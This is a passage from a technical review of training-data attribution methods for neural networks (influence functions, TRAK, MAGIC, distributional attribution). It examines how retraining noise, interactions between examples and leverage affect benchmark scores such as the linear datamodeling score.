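$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho]=\frac{(M-2)\rho+3\tau}{M+1},$$

where $\rho$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Kendall's value is usually closer to zero, so it pulls the average down. For normally distributed data with $\rho=0.40$, $\tau$ is about 0.27. Four subsets would then give 0.32 on average, and 100 subsets would give 0.396.

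Averaging over thousands of test examples doesn't help, since the bias is in the same direction for all of them. But $\tau$ is easy to estimate without bias, which leads to a simple correction that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

For one attribution method on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues found that four subsets with this correction gave a typical error of 3.2% relative to the score from all 300 subsets. With 32 subsets, the corrected score was as accurate as the ordinary score with 96. The experiment averaged outputs over 40 seeds per subset and used 2,000 test images, so four subsets wouldn't be enough for a single test image.

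The correction saves computation, but it can't make a low published score high, because with the usual 100 subsets the bias is only about 1% of the score.

### Attribution ensembles

Park and colleagues used an attribution ensemble in TRAK, a method they introduced with the LDS. TRAK approximates the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and applies a formula for leave-one-out influence in logistic regression. It then averages the results over networks trained on different random halves of the training data. For some tasks, it also shrinks all scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero.

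Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 100 independently trained networks gave an LDS of 0.355, while 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave 0.329.

Vary and colleagues showed that a researcher can predict the benefit without training a large ensemble. The differences between members reveal the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores, $c$. If $K$ members have a Pearson correlation of $r_K$ after correction for retraining noise, the forecast for $E$ members is

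$$r_E=r_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

Two members were usually enough for the forecast. The forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured scores on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one network per member needed five members because its scores were so noisy.

If scores from one GPT-2 model contained as much noise as signal, the models in an ensemble of ten with an LDS of 0.46 would each score about 0.34 alone. Basu and colleagues tested influence estimates from individual networks, so ensemble results may overstate how well those estimates perform.

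### How much noise explains on WikiText-2

Vary and colleagues tested influence functions using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately, which makes the inverse Hessian practical to compute with for a whole network. Each layer's curvature is approximated using two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along the main directions that these matrices define. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs requires storing a few million numbers instead of a trillion. The approximation never has negative curvature, so a tiny amount of damping is enough to make it invertible.

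On WikiText-2, an ensemble of ten EK-FAC estimates had a five-seed LDS of 0.464, close to the 0.468 ± 0.015 already reported for the same setup. Seed noise explains very little of the gap between this score and a perfect one. Correcting for the noise by dividing by the factor of 0.96 raises the score only to about 0.48. For noise alone to explain the gap, the noise-to-signal ratio would have to be about 17, more than 40 times the measured median.

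Still, 0.48 is not a bad score for approximate influence functions in a deep network, tested by removing half of the training data. Their predictions are clearly informative about retraining. But the remaining gap must come from something other than retraining noise, such as errors in the estimates, leftover noise in the ensemble, or a combined effect of removing examples that differs from the sum of their individual effects. EK-FAC also left out GPT-2's embeddings, the parameters that represent individual words and word pieces.

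### How much noise explains on CIFAR-10 and QNLI

Noise matters much more on CIFAR-10, where correcting a five-seed score raises it by about 30%. Vary and colleagues trained their ResNets and BERT models the same way as Park and colleagues, so the measured ratios also give a rough correction for the scores in *TRAK*. The table shows those scores after correction, using the median ratio for all test examples.

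| Method | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, corrected | QNLI, published | QNLI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.271 | 0.35 | 0.416 | 0.42 |
| Datamodels | 0.199 | 0.26 | 0.344 | 0.35 |
| TracIn | 0.056 | 0.07 | 0.077 | 0.08 |
| Influence functions, last layer | 0.037 | 0.05 | 0.114 | 0.12 |

The score of 0.037 for influence functions looks like strong support for the fragility claim. Noise can't explain the low score, because the factor of 0.77 applies equally to every method tested on the same networks, and TRAK scored seven times higher.

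But the score is mostly evidence about one implementation. Park and colleagues computed influence from the last layer's gradients only, because the iterative procedure diverged or ran out of memory when they included more layers. They used a single network and calculated the scores for only 50 to 100 test images. Epifano and colleagues' replication also used only the last layer.

TRAK is closely related to influence functions. Park and colleagues note that their formula for a single network can also be derived as an influence function, with a simpler matrix, the generalised Gauss–Newton approximation, in place of the Hessian. So a method of the same family, using the gradients of all layers and averaging over 20 networks, did far better. We can't tell from this comparison which of these changes mattered most, but 0.037 isn't the limit for this kind of estimate on CIFAR-10.

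The datamodels in this table were fitted to 5,000 trained networks for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for QNLI. The CIFAR-10 datamodels scored lower than TRAK because 5,000 networks are too few to estimate the 50,000 weights needed for each test image. Ilyas and colleagues found that a fit to 300,000 networks without a penalty on large weights predicted worse than a fit to 10,000 with one.

### Extrapolating to single removals

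The ratios for halves also give an estimate of how noisy a leave-one-out test would be on the same networks. Vary and colleagues did not measure this. The calculation below assumes that effects are additive and that retraining is as noisy with the full dataset as with half of it.

For CIFAR-10, the ratio for single removals is $3.43\times 50{,}000/4$, or about 43,000. With one training run per removal, a perfect predictor of expected influence would have a correlation of about 0.005 with the retraining results. Raising the reliability to 0.5 would take about 43,000 runs for each removed image.

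This applies to images chosen at random, most of which have very little effect on any particular test image. A researcher who deletes only the most influential images gets a stronger signal. How much stronger depends on how concentrated the effects are, but there is a limit. Let $T$ be the sum of the squared deviations of all the $a_i$ from their mean. On random halves the signal variance is about $T/4$. Among any $m$ single removals it can't exceed $T/m$, a value it reaches only if those $m$ examples account for all of $T$. If $\lambda$ is the ratio for halves, the ratio for the $m$ removals is therefore at least $m\lambda/4$, and the highest possible score with one run per removal is

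$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m\lambda/4}}.$$

The last column of the table uses $m=40$, the number of images that Basu and colleagues removed in their main experiments.

| Dataset | Training examples | Ratio for single removals | Cap for random examples | Highest possible cap for 40 chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 43,000 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 2,400 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
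| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 450 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Some test images do depend heavily on a few training images. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to search for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given CIFAR-10 test image. Removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth of the 300 test images they tried, and removing 250 or fewer was enough for about half. But in practice, 40 images won't account for the entire effect of the training data, so the cap will usually be below 0.17 for a test image with the median ratio.

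Basu and colleagues measured correlations between 0.36 and 0.69 on CIFAR-10 for their highest-loss test images with weight decay. These are well above 0.17, so their test can't have been as noisy as one that retrains from scratch. Their warm starts explain why, because starting warm removes the noise from random initialisation. Their networks, test images and measure of output also differed from those of Vary and colleagues. The extrapolation is a strong argument against testing influence functions by deleting single images and retraining from scratch, but it doesn't show that the published warm-start results were mostly noise.

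The assumption about equal noise could be wrong in either direction. Networks trained on all 50,000 images may be more consistent than those trained on 25,000, which would lower the ratio. But a single image probably matters less when the training set contains twice as many similar images, which would raise the ratio. Neither effect seems likely to change a ratio of 43,000 enough to make single runs informative for typical images.

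### The limit set by interactions

Even without noise, no method that adds up individual scores can reach an LDS of 1 if the effects of training examples depend on one another in ways that change the order of the subsets. Suppose two training images are duplicates, and the output rises by 1 if at least one of them is in the subset. Write $x$ and $y$ for their presence, each 0 or 1. The effect is

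$$x+y-xy.$$

The product term is an interaction, because the second image adds nothing when the first is already in the subset. The best additive approximation gives each image a score of ½. For random halves, the effect has a variance of 3/16, of which the additive part explains 2/16, so the highest possible Pearson correlation is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. A thousand such pairs scattered among 50,000 training images would give nearly the same limit.

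If a share $h$ of the signal variance is additive, an additive method can reach a Pearson correlation of at most $\sqrt{h}$. Attenuation from noise lowers the score of a perfect additive method further, to $\sqrt{h}/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. The noise correction removes only the denominator, which leaves $\sqrt{h}$.

The size of the interactions depends on which output is measured. Park and colleagues warn that an output far from linear in the training examples limits the score of every attribution method, and they used the log-odds of the correct class instead of the loss. Suppose each of two groups of images raises the log-odds by 4, starting from zero. The first group lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.02, and the second can lower it by only another 0.02, so the groups interact strongly in the loss even though their effects on the log-odds add up. Spearman correlation reduces this problem somewhat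 because it uses only the order of the subsets, which a curve that only rises or only falls doesn't scramble. But individual scores calculated for the loss may still add up to the wrong ranking. For QNLI, Park and colleagues also removed a function at the end of BERT that flattened large outputs, because this raised the LDS.

Interactions could explain the gap on WikiText-2, where the output was the loss. The corrected score of 0.48 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.5. If EK-FAC's scores were the best possible additive ones, additive effects would account for 0.5², or one quarter, of the signal variance, and interactions would have to account for the other three quarters. Fitting a datamodel to a very large number of subsets would test this, since with enough data it approaches the best additive predictor. A higher score from any other method on the same networks would also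 prove that the limit for additive scores is above 0.48.

On CIFAR-10, interactions seem less important. Ilyas and colleagues tested datamodels on new random halves of the training set and also used them to predict the effect of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images. The removal predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the measured effects. Both results pool different test images, and the second also pools groups of different sizes, which makes agreement easier. Even so, the results would be hard to explain if interactions dominated the effects of training data. Interactions also can't explain why last-layer influence functions scored so far below TRAK, because they impose the same limit on every additive method.

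### Accuracy on halves and accuracy on single examples

A high LDS doesn't guarantee accurate leave-one-out estimates, because an example's effect can depend on how much other data is present. Deleting one of the two duplicate images from the full dataset changes nothing because the other remains, so its leave-one-out influence is zero. In a random half of the data, the other copy is missing about half the time, so the example's average effect is ½. A score of ½ is therefore best for the LDS but wrong for leave-one-out influence, and a method that correctly reported zero would get no credit for these images in the LDS.

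Two unrelated images that each raise the output by ½ would have the same additive scores as the duplicates, but removing one of the unrelated images from the full dataset would lower the output by ½. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that different ways for the output to depend on the training subset can have the same individual scores, so a test that uses only those scores can't distinguish them.

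A few large effects can also dominate the LDS. Suppose 100 of 50,000 training examples have effects about 50 times as large as the rest, with effects of both signs in each group. A method that scores those 100 perfectly and gives every other example zero would have a noise-free Pearson correlation of 0.91 on random halves, even though its scores would contain no information about the other 99.8% of the training set. Such a method would be useful for finding the most important examples, but not for learning what a particular ordinary example did.

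TRAK may work partly in this way. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the method mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Approximating the model as linear causes substantial errors in the scores, but the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy even that separation. Large networks usually have more parameters than examples, so the result may not carry over to them.

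Park and colleagues also compared individual scores with datamodel weights on CIFAR-10, counting only training images whose weight wasn't zero. TRAK's scores from 100 networks had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with those weights, and last-layer influence functions had a correlation of 0.03. The datamodel weights are estimates that contain errors, so 0.26 probably understates the agreement with the true average effects. But a method can predict the outputs of networks trained on random halves fairly well while its scores for individual images remain uncertain.

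Some evidence comes from networks trained on nearly all of the data. Park and colleagues removed the 400 images that TRAK rated most helpful for matching a picture to its caption, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained ten times. The match between picture and caption fell by 0.36 on their scale, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 most similar images. This shows that TRAK can find influential groups in a nearly complete dataset. It doesn't test the score of any single image, and neither does the prediction experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which the smallest groups removed contained ten images.

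## Tests that fix the random choices or compare whole distributions

Averaging over seeds takes many training runs and reveals little about any particular network. Researchers can instead fix every random choice, so the same data always produce the same network. They can also train many networks with and without some of the data and compare the whole distribution of results, including how much the networks disagree.

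### Differentiating through a training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) targeted seed-specific influence. They fixed the initial weights, the data order and all other random choices, then tried to predict how that one network would have turned out with different training data.

Give every training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it is removed. With the random choices fixed, the final loss on a test example is an ordinary function $f(w)$ of these weights. MAGIC calculates the derivative of $f$ with respect to every weight, starting from the full dataset. To predict the effect of removing a set $S$, it adds up the derivatives:

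$$\Delta f(S)\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

Influence functions estimate this derivative from the final network alone, on the assumption that training has reached a minimum. MAGIC follows the steps that training actually took. For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, let $r_t$ be the first-order change in the parameters after $t$ steps when example $z$ is missing. Then

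$$r_{t+1}=r_t-\eta\left(H_t\,r_t-\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\right),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The gradient term is the direct effect of leaving out $z$ at this step, and the Hessian term carries forward the effect of leaving it out earlier. If training settles at a minimum, $r_t$ stops changing when $H\,r=\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which is the equation behind the influence function. If training stops earlier, the two estimates can differ.

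MAGIC does the calculation in reverse, from the test loss at the end of training back to the first step. One backward pass gives the derivative for every training example, but each test example needs its own pass. Each pass takes three to five times as long as training the network. For one CIFAR-10 test image, this took about 15 minutes on a single GPU.

The derivative is only useful if the loss responds smoothly to the weights, so that doubling a small change in a weight roughly doubles its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom warn that many standard training procedures are not smooth and must be modified. One simple fix was to train for a few hundred steps and measure the examples' influence only after that, but the scores then miss any influence from the early steps.

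### Fixed-seed scores for MAGIC and the baselines

To test the predictions, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and calculated the LDS. They did this for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on more than 250,000 examples of instructions and answers. They compared the predictions with those of two baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions.

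With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. The baselines scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than random guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, while the baselines' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

The seed was fixed in this test, so seed noise can't explain the baselines' low scores. A deterministic process can still be too erratic to predict, but MAGIC predicted these outputs without any retraining on the subsets, which is evidence that they were predictable. If MAGIC had scored low, it would have been unclear whether the outputs were unpredictable or the derivative was a poor guide to them.

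Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the fixed-seed test with 300 retrained models for each removal fraction. Their method, SPELL, is meant to reduce the number of backward passes. A single pass can handle a weighted combination of test losses, so SPELL uses a few combinations and reconstructs the scores for each test example from them. The last column of the table gives the baselines' scores in the first study and SPELL's in the second, where SPELL used 50 passes for 500 test examples.

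| Study | Training run | Data removed | LDS, exact derivative | LDS, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | 1% | 0.97 | chance |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Chen and colleagues | Small language model, fine-tuning | 1% | 0.995 | 0.39 |
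| Chen and colleagues | Small language model, fine-tuning | 5% | 0.996 | 0.39 |

SPELL approximates the same derivatives for the same networks, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.34 must come from the approximation. The results for TRAK and EK-FAC are harder to interpret.

### Are the baselines predicting something else?

TRAK averages its scores over several networks, which makes it better suited to estimating expected influence than influence in a single run, so a fixed-seed test may underrate it. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-network predictions over seeds would give perfect predictions of expected behaviour, but single-network predictions can't be recovered from that average.

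The noise ratios that Vary and colleagues measured on random halves suggest, as a rough estimate, that a perfect predictor of expected outputs should score at least 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on WikiText-2 in a fixed-seed test on halves. These are the same factors as for one seed per subset. The predictor could score higher with a fixed seed because any seed effect that all subsets share cancels.

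If these figures carry over to the MAGIC test, the difference in targets could at most halve the baselines' scores on CIFAR-10. A baseline that scored 0.25 would then have a correlation of no more than about 0.53 with expected influence. TRAK also scored only about 0.35 on CIFAR-10, after correction for noise, when tested against expected outputs, the target it suits best. Most of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 therefore looks like real error in the baselines.

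This calculation's weak point is its use of random halves of the data, whereas the MAGIC test removed 1%. An example's effect in a nearly complete dataset may vary more between seeds than its average effect across random halves. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found very large variation of this kind. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, and used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

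For the larger model, they attributed four windows of 100 training steps, each starting from a saved checkpoint. They then removed random subsets of blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the results with the predictions. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. But when they scored the same blocks in runs with other seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09.

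A block's influence was therefore real and predictable within a run, but almost unrelated to its influence in another run. The low agreement that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found between initialisations may also reflect real differences between runs rather than faulty measurement.

A fixed-seed test can also understate how well an estimator predicts expected influence. If two runs' scores have a correlation of 0.09, a perfect predictor of the average would be expected to score only $\sqrt{0.09}=0.3$ on either run. In these models, a baseline that scores 0.25 could therefore be nearly perfect at predicting expected influence. Testing TRAK and EK-FAC on both fixed-seed and expected influence, with the same networks and the same removed subsets, would settle whether this is true of them. Averaging MAGIC's scores over seeds would provide a strong competitor for predicting expected influence.

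Some patterns carried over between runs. In the validated windows, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common as usual among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks. So a researcher could learn which kinds of text the model was most sensitive to, even though the ranking of individual blocks applied to only one run.

### Larger removals and longer runs

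MAGIC uses a straight-line approximation around the full dataset, so it should become less accurate as more data are removed. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. Squaring these correlations suggests that the share of variation the approximation misses rose from about 17% to 40%. Ilyas and Engstrom also saw a decline when they removed up to 20%.

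The standard LDS removes half of the data, far outside the range in which these studies found near-perfect predictions. MAGIC's score of 0.96 therefore can't be compared with TRAK's or EK-FAC's scores on random halves. When half of the data is removed, a method that estimates average effects across many subsets might even do better than an exact derivative at the full dataset.

The language model in the table showed no decline. Chen and colleagues estimated the influence of only its fine-tuning data, 2,048 passages from a set of short stories, and always started fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a network less than training from scratch, which may keep the straight-line approximation accurate for larger removals.

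Long runs are harder to handle. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards, which would multiply it by at least $10^{52}$ over the whole run. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can only hold numbers up to about $3\times10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score.

Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass gave every block a finite score, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from 12 subsets, so chance alone would typically produce values of about ±0.3, and the test can't distinguish a useless method from a moderately good one. A window of 400 steps had an LDS of −0.08, but it also used a different batch size from the successful shorter windows.

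In runs like these, a low score for influence functions would be hard to interpret even with the seed fixed, because no method has predicted the retrained outputs accurately and they may not be predictable. The evidence against the baselines is strongest in the shorter, smoother runs where MAGIC succeeds.

### Why the same seed may not give comparable runs

Setting the same seed before two training runs doesn't make them comparable if one run has less data. If the training program deletes an example before shuffling, the same random numbers can put the remaining examples in a completely different order. Even if the order stays the same, every example after the deleted one moves up one place, so each later batch loses one example and gains another. Random image crops and dropout can shift in the same way if the program draws new random numbers for each example. Removing data may also shorten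 an epoch, so the network trains for fewer steps.

MAGIC's retraining test avoids these shifts by keeping the original batches and setting the weight of each removed example to zero, so the example keeps its place in the batch but adds nothing to the gradient. This may not remove the example's influence entirely. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales an example's signals using the other examples in the batch, an image with zero weight can still affect how the network processes the rest of the batch.

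Even very small changes in training order may matter. *f-INE* illustrates the problem with two training runs on MNIST that differ only in the order of two images. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures how much each random choice contributes to the spread between runs in image-generating models, using a standard score for image quality. The spread was 51% as large when only the data order varied as when everything varied, and 67% as large when only the initial weights varied. The models and measure are different, but these results suggest that sharing initial weights won't help much if the batches differ.

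Two training runs can still differ slightly when all the software's random choices are fixed. When several GPUs add up rounded numbers in a different order, the last digits change, and Jordan found that this can be enough to alter a whole run. At the growth rate of 0.45% per step implied by the derivatives in the arithmetic models, a small difference would become ten million times larger after about 3,600 steps. Growth can't continue at this rate forever, but after that many steps the two runs may have little in common. A simple check is to train twice with all random choices fixed and nothing removed, and compare the difference in loss with the effects to be measured.

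Pairs of runs with the same seed can also help a researcher who wants expected influence. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the test loss across seeds, and $c$ the correlation between the losses of the two networks in a pair. The difference between them then has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-c).$$

If the runs stay close and $c=0.99$, this variance is $0.02\sigma^2$. If they drift apart completely and $c=0$, it is $2\sigma^2$, twice the variance from comparing each retrained network with a precisely known average for the full dataset. Pairing is worthwhile only if $c$ is above 0.5.

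Keeping the batches fixed can also change what the test measures. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems that influence which data they see next. Removing an example from such a system changes the later data, and a test with fixed batches would miss that part of the example's effect.

### Comparing whole distributions

Nguyen and colleagues had proposed looking at the spread of leave-one-out results as well as their mean. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues turn this idea into a general definition. Training on a dataset $D$ with random seeds produces a distribution of outputs, $\mu_D$. The distributional influence of an example $z$ is the difference between the distributions with and without it:

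$$\text{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\left(\mu_D,\ \mu_{D\setminus z}\right).$$

The researcher chooses the measure of difference, $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is the difference in means, the result is expected influence. $\Delta$ can also be the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution must move to match the other. To compute the Wasserstein distance between two equally large sets of runs, the researcher sorts both sets of losses, pairs them by rank, and takes the root mean square of the differences.

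Suppose a network chooses between two classes. When it is trained with a certain example, its loss on a test example is 0.4 in half of the runs and 0.6 in the other half. When it is trained without that example, the loss is 0.1 in half of the runs and 0.9 in the other half. The mean is 0.5 either way, so the training example's expected influence is zero. But removing it raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.16, and the Wasserstein distance between the two loss distributions is 0.3. With two classes, a loss below about 0.69 means that the network chose the right class, so removing the training example takes the network from being right in every run to being wrong in half of them.

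The distributions alone don't show how any particular run changed. The networks at 0.4 may have moved to 0.1 and those at 0.6 to 0.9, so that every loss changed by 0.3. Or the networks at 0.4 may have moved to 0.9 and those at 0.6 to 0.1, so that every loss changed by 0.5. Pairing the losses by rank, as in the first case, gives the smallest possible root mean square change, so the typical size of the seed-specific influence is at least 0.3.

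To predict the new distribution without retraining, a researcher can train many networks on the full dataset and add the estimated effect of the removal to each network's output. Predicting a change in spread this way is harder than predicting a change in the mean. If $y$ is a network's output and $d$ the effect of the removal on it, the variance changes by

$$2\operatorname{Cov}(y,d)+\operatorname{Var}(d).$$

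An estimator that predicts the average effect correctly can still get this wrong if it doesn't predict which networks move up and which move down.

### Experiments with distributions

In a simple regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions. On MNIST, they used influence functions to pick training images whose removal should make the network's output vary less without changing its mean much, and retraining confirmed this.

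They also removed a random 10% of the data 20 times and trained 50 networks on each remaining subset, using MNIST and a dataset on the strength of concrete. The ranking of subsets by change in mean was nearly unrelated to the ranking by change in variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, about what chance would give. The overlap between the mean and Wasserstein rankings was 47% on the concrete data and 54% on MNIST. Some of this disagreement could be noise, since a variance estimated from 50 runs typically has an error of about 20%.

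None of the influence function methods predicted changes in variance well. The only method that did was unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through the training steps, as MAGIC does. The influence functions' success on MNIST is consistent with this result, because finding a few images with a large effect on the variance is easier than ranking random subsets.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance for future benchmarks. But this distance can't be negative, so noise gives even an example with no effect a positive score. With 50 runs in each group and normally distributed losses, chance produces a distance of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This could be much larger than the real effect of deleting a single example. Comparing two separate sets of networks trained on the full data would show how large a distance to expect from chance.

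### When influence functions follow from this approach

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that training finds a unique minimum, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions can also arise when the loss has many minima. As training continues, the derivative through the training steps approaches the influence function at whichever minimum the network reaches, apart from a possible component in directions where the loss is completely flat.

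The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, a loss with bounded and smoothly changing curvature, and fast enough convergence near the minima. Every direction at a minimum must be either completely flat or curved by at least some fixed amount. The removed example's gradient must also have no component in the flat directions, because otherwise the example's effect on the parameters would keep growing. In the experiment on the concrete data, the correlation between the two kinds of estimate reached about 90% late in training and was higher for smaller step sizes.

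A second proof treats the trained network as a random draw from a distribution concentrated on the lowest points of the loss. Shifting each network by its influence estimate gives nearly the best approximation to the distribution after a small change in an example's weight. One condition is that the example's loss is the same at all the lowest points. Networks that can fit every training example perfectly meet this condition under squared error, because each example's loss is zero at those points. The gradient of each example's loss is also zero there, so the influence function predicts no change. This prediction is correct as long as the example keeps some weight. When its weight reaches zero, networks that fit it badly become equally good solutions, and the distribution can change abruptly. The proof therefore supports influence functions more strongly for small changes in weight than for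 complete removal.

### Leave-one-out retraining with hundreds of seeds

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested single deletions on the concrete data. Averaging over hundreds of seeds per deletion raised the correlation from near zero to almost 90%. They concluded that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". The retrained networks used different seeds from the original ones, so the agreement didn't depend on keeping the runs close together.

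The high score was for unrolled differentiation, though, and doesn't automatically extend to influence functions. If influence functions' 90% correlation with unrolled differentiation also held for these deletions, their correlation with the average retraining results would have to be at least 0.62, the minimum for two quantities that each correlate at 0.9 with a third. The network had only about 34,000 parameters and trained for 580 steps, and even at that scale each deletion needed hundreds of runs.

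## Errors that remain when seed noise is absent

When a model's loss has a single minimum, training to convergence reaches the same parameters under every seed, so retraining once gives the exact effect of a deletion. Any difference between this effect and an influence estimate is then an error in the estimate. These simple models show how large that error can get even without the complications of deep networks.

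### Removing one example in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, with weights that minimise the squared error. Write $x$ for the features of the removed example, $e$ for its residual (the actual value minus the prediction), and $H=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ for the Hessian of half the total squared error. The influence function estimates the change in the parameters as $-H^{-1}x\,e$. But deleting the example also deletes its own term from the Hessian, which leaves $H-xx^\top$. Because the loss is exactly quadratic, using this smaller Hessian gives the exact change:

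$$-(H-xx^\top)^{-1}x\,e=\frac{-H^{-1}x\,e}{1-h},\qquad h=x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

Statisticians call $h$ the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the model's prediction for the example depends on that example's own value.

Suppose we fit a line through the origin to five points. Four of them have $x=1$ and $y=1$, and the fifth has $x=2$ and $y=4$. The fitted slope is 1.5, the residual of the fifth point is 1, and its leverage is 4/8, or 0.5. The influence function predicts that deleting the fifth point will lower the slope by 0.25, but the slope falls by 0.5, to 1. The prediction is half the true change because it uses the curvature of the loss on all five points, and deleting the fifth point halves that curvature.

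Without a penalty on the size of the parameters, the examples' leverages add up to the number of parameters. A model with 100 examples per parameter therefore has an average leverage of 0.01, and the error is negligible for most examples. With two examples per parameter, the average is 0.5.

If every example had the same leverage, this error would only rescale the estimates, and their correlation with the true effects wouldn't change. When leverage varies, the error can also change the ranking of the examples. Suppose two examples have influence estimates of 0.3 and 0.2, with leverages of 0.1 and 0.6. Their true effects are 0.33 and 0.5, so the example with the smaller estimate has the larger effect.

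### Logistic regression with many features

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins looked for this error in classifiers. They fitted logistic regression, with a mild penalty on parameter size, to features from pretrained networks or, for the Enron emails, to word counts. A very strict stopping rule ensured that each fit reached the global optimum.

Their correction divides each influence estimate by $1-h$, where $h$ is a version of leverage adapted to logistic regression. This takes little extra computation because the inverse Hessian is already available. To predict the effect of deleting a group, they add up the corrected estimates.

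The last column of the table is the number of features divided by the number of examples, which is the highest possible average leverage. The penalty lowers the actual average.

| Task | Features | Training examples | Highest average leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds (ESC-50) | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Cars or trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
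| Dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | close to 1 |
| Spam or genuine emails (Enron) | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

On the first five tasks, they deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the model. They chose some groups at random, some for their similarity and some for their high estimated influence. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the change, while the rescaled estimates were close to the actual change in almost every case. The paper shows these errors in scatter plots and doesn't give an average for either method.

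For cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates also put the groups in the wrong order. The relation between predicted and actual effects depended on how the researchers had chosen the group, and it wasn't monotonic when all the groups were combined. A retraining test can therefore produce a poor rank correlation without any noise.

Two further experiments fit the leverage explanation. On the film reviews, ordinary estimates were accurate when there were many more examples than features, and got worse as Rubinstein and Hopkins shrank the training set. On the dogs and fish, the estimates became accurate only under a strong penalty. Such a penalty adds curvature that remains when an example is deleted, so each example supplies a smaller share of the total curvature. This may partly explain why weight decay often raised the correlations that Basu and colleagues measured.

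They also tested single deletions by adding a wrongly labelled test image to the car and truck data, then predicting how deleting it would change the model's output for that image. Ordinary influence functions again underestimated the effect, and the rescaled estimates were much closer. Someone using ordinary influence functions to look for poisoned data could therefore underrate the examples that distort the model most.

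The correction isn't exact for groups, because it leaves out the curvature that the deleted examples share. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that in linear regression with random data, this omission matters little when the number of deletions is far below $n/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers only about $n/d^2$ deletions. For 40,000 examples and 512 features, the first limit is roughly 1,800 deletions and the second is less than one. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) also derives lower bounds on the error, which matter because a weak guarantee doesn't prove that an estimate is bad.

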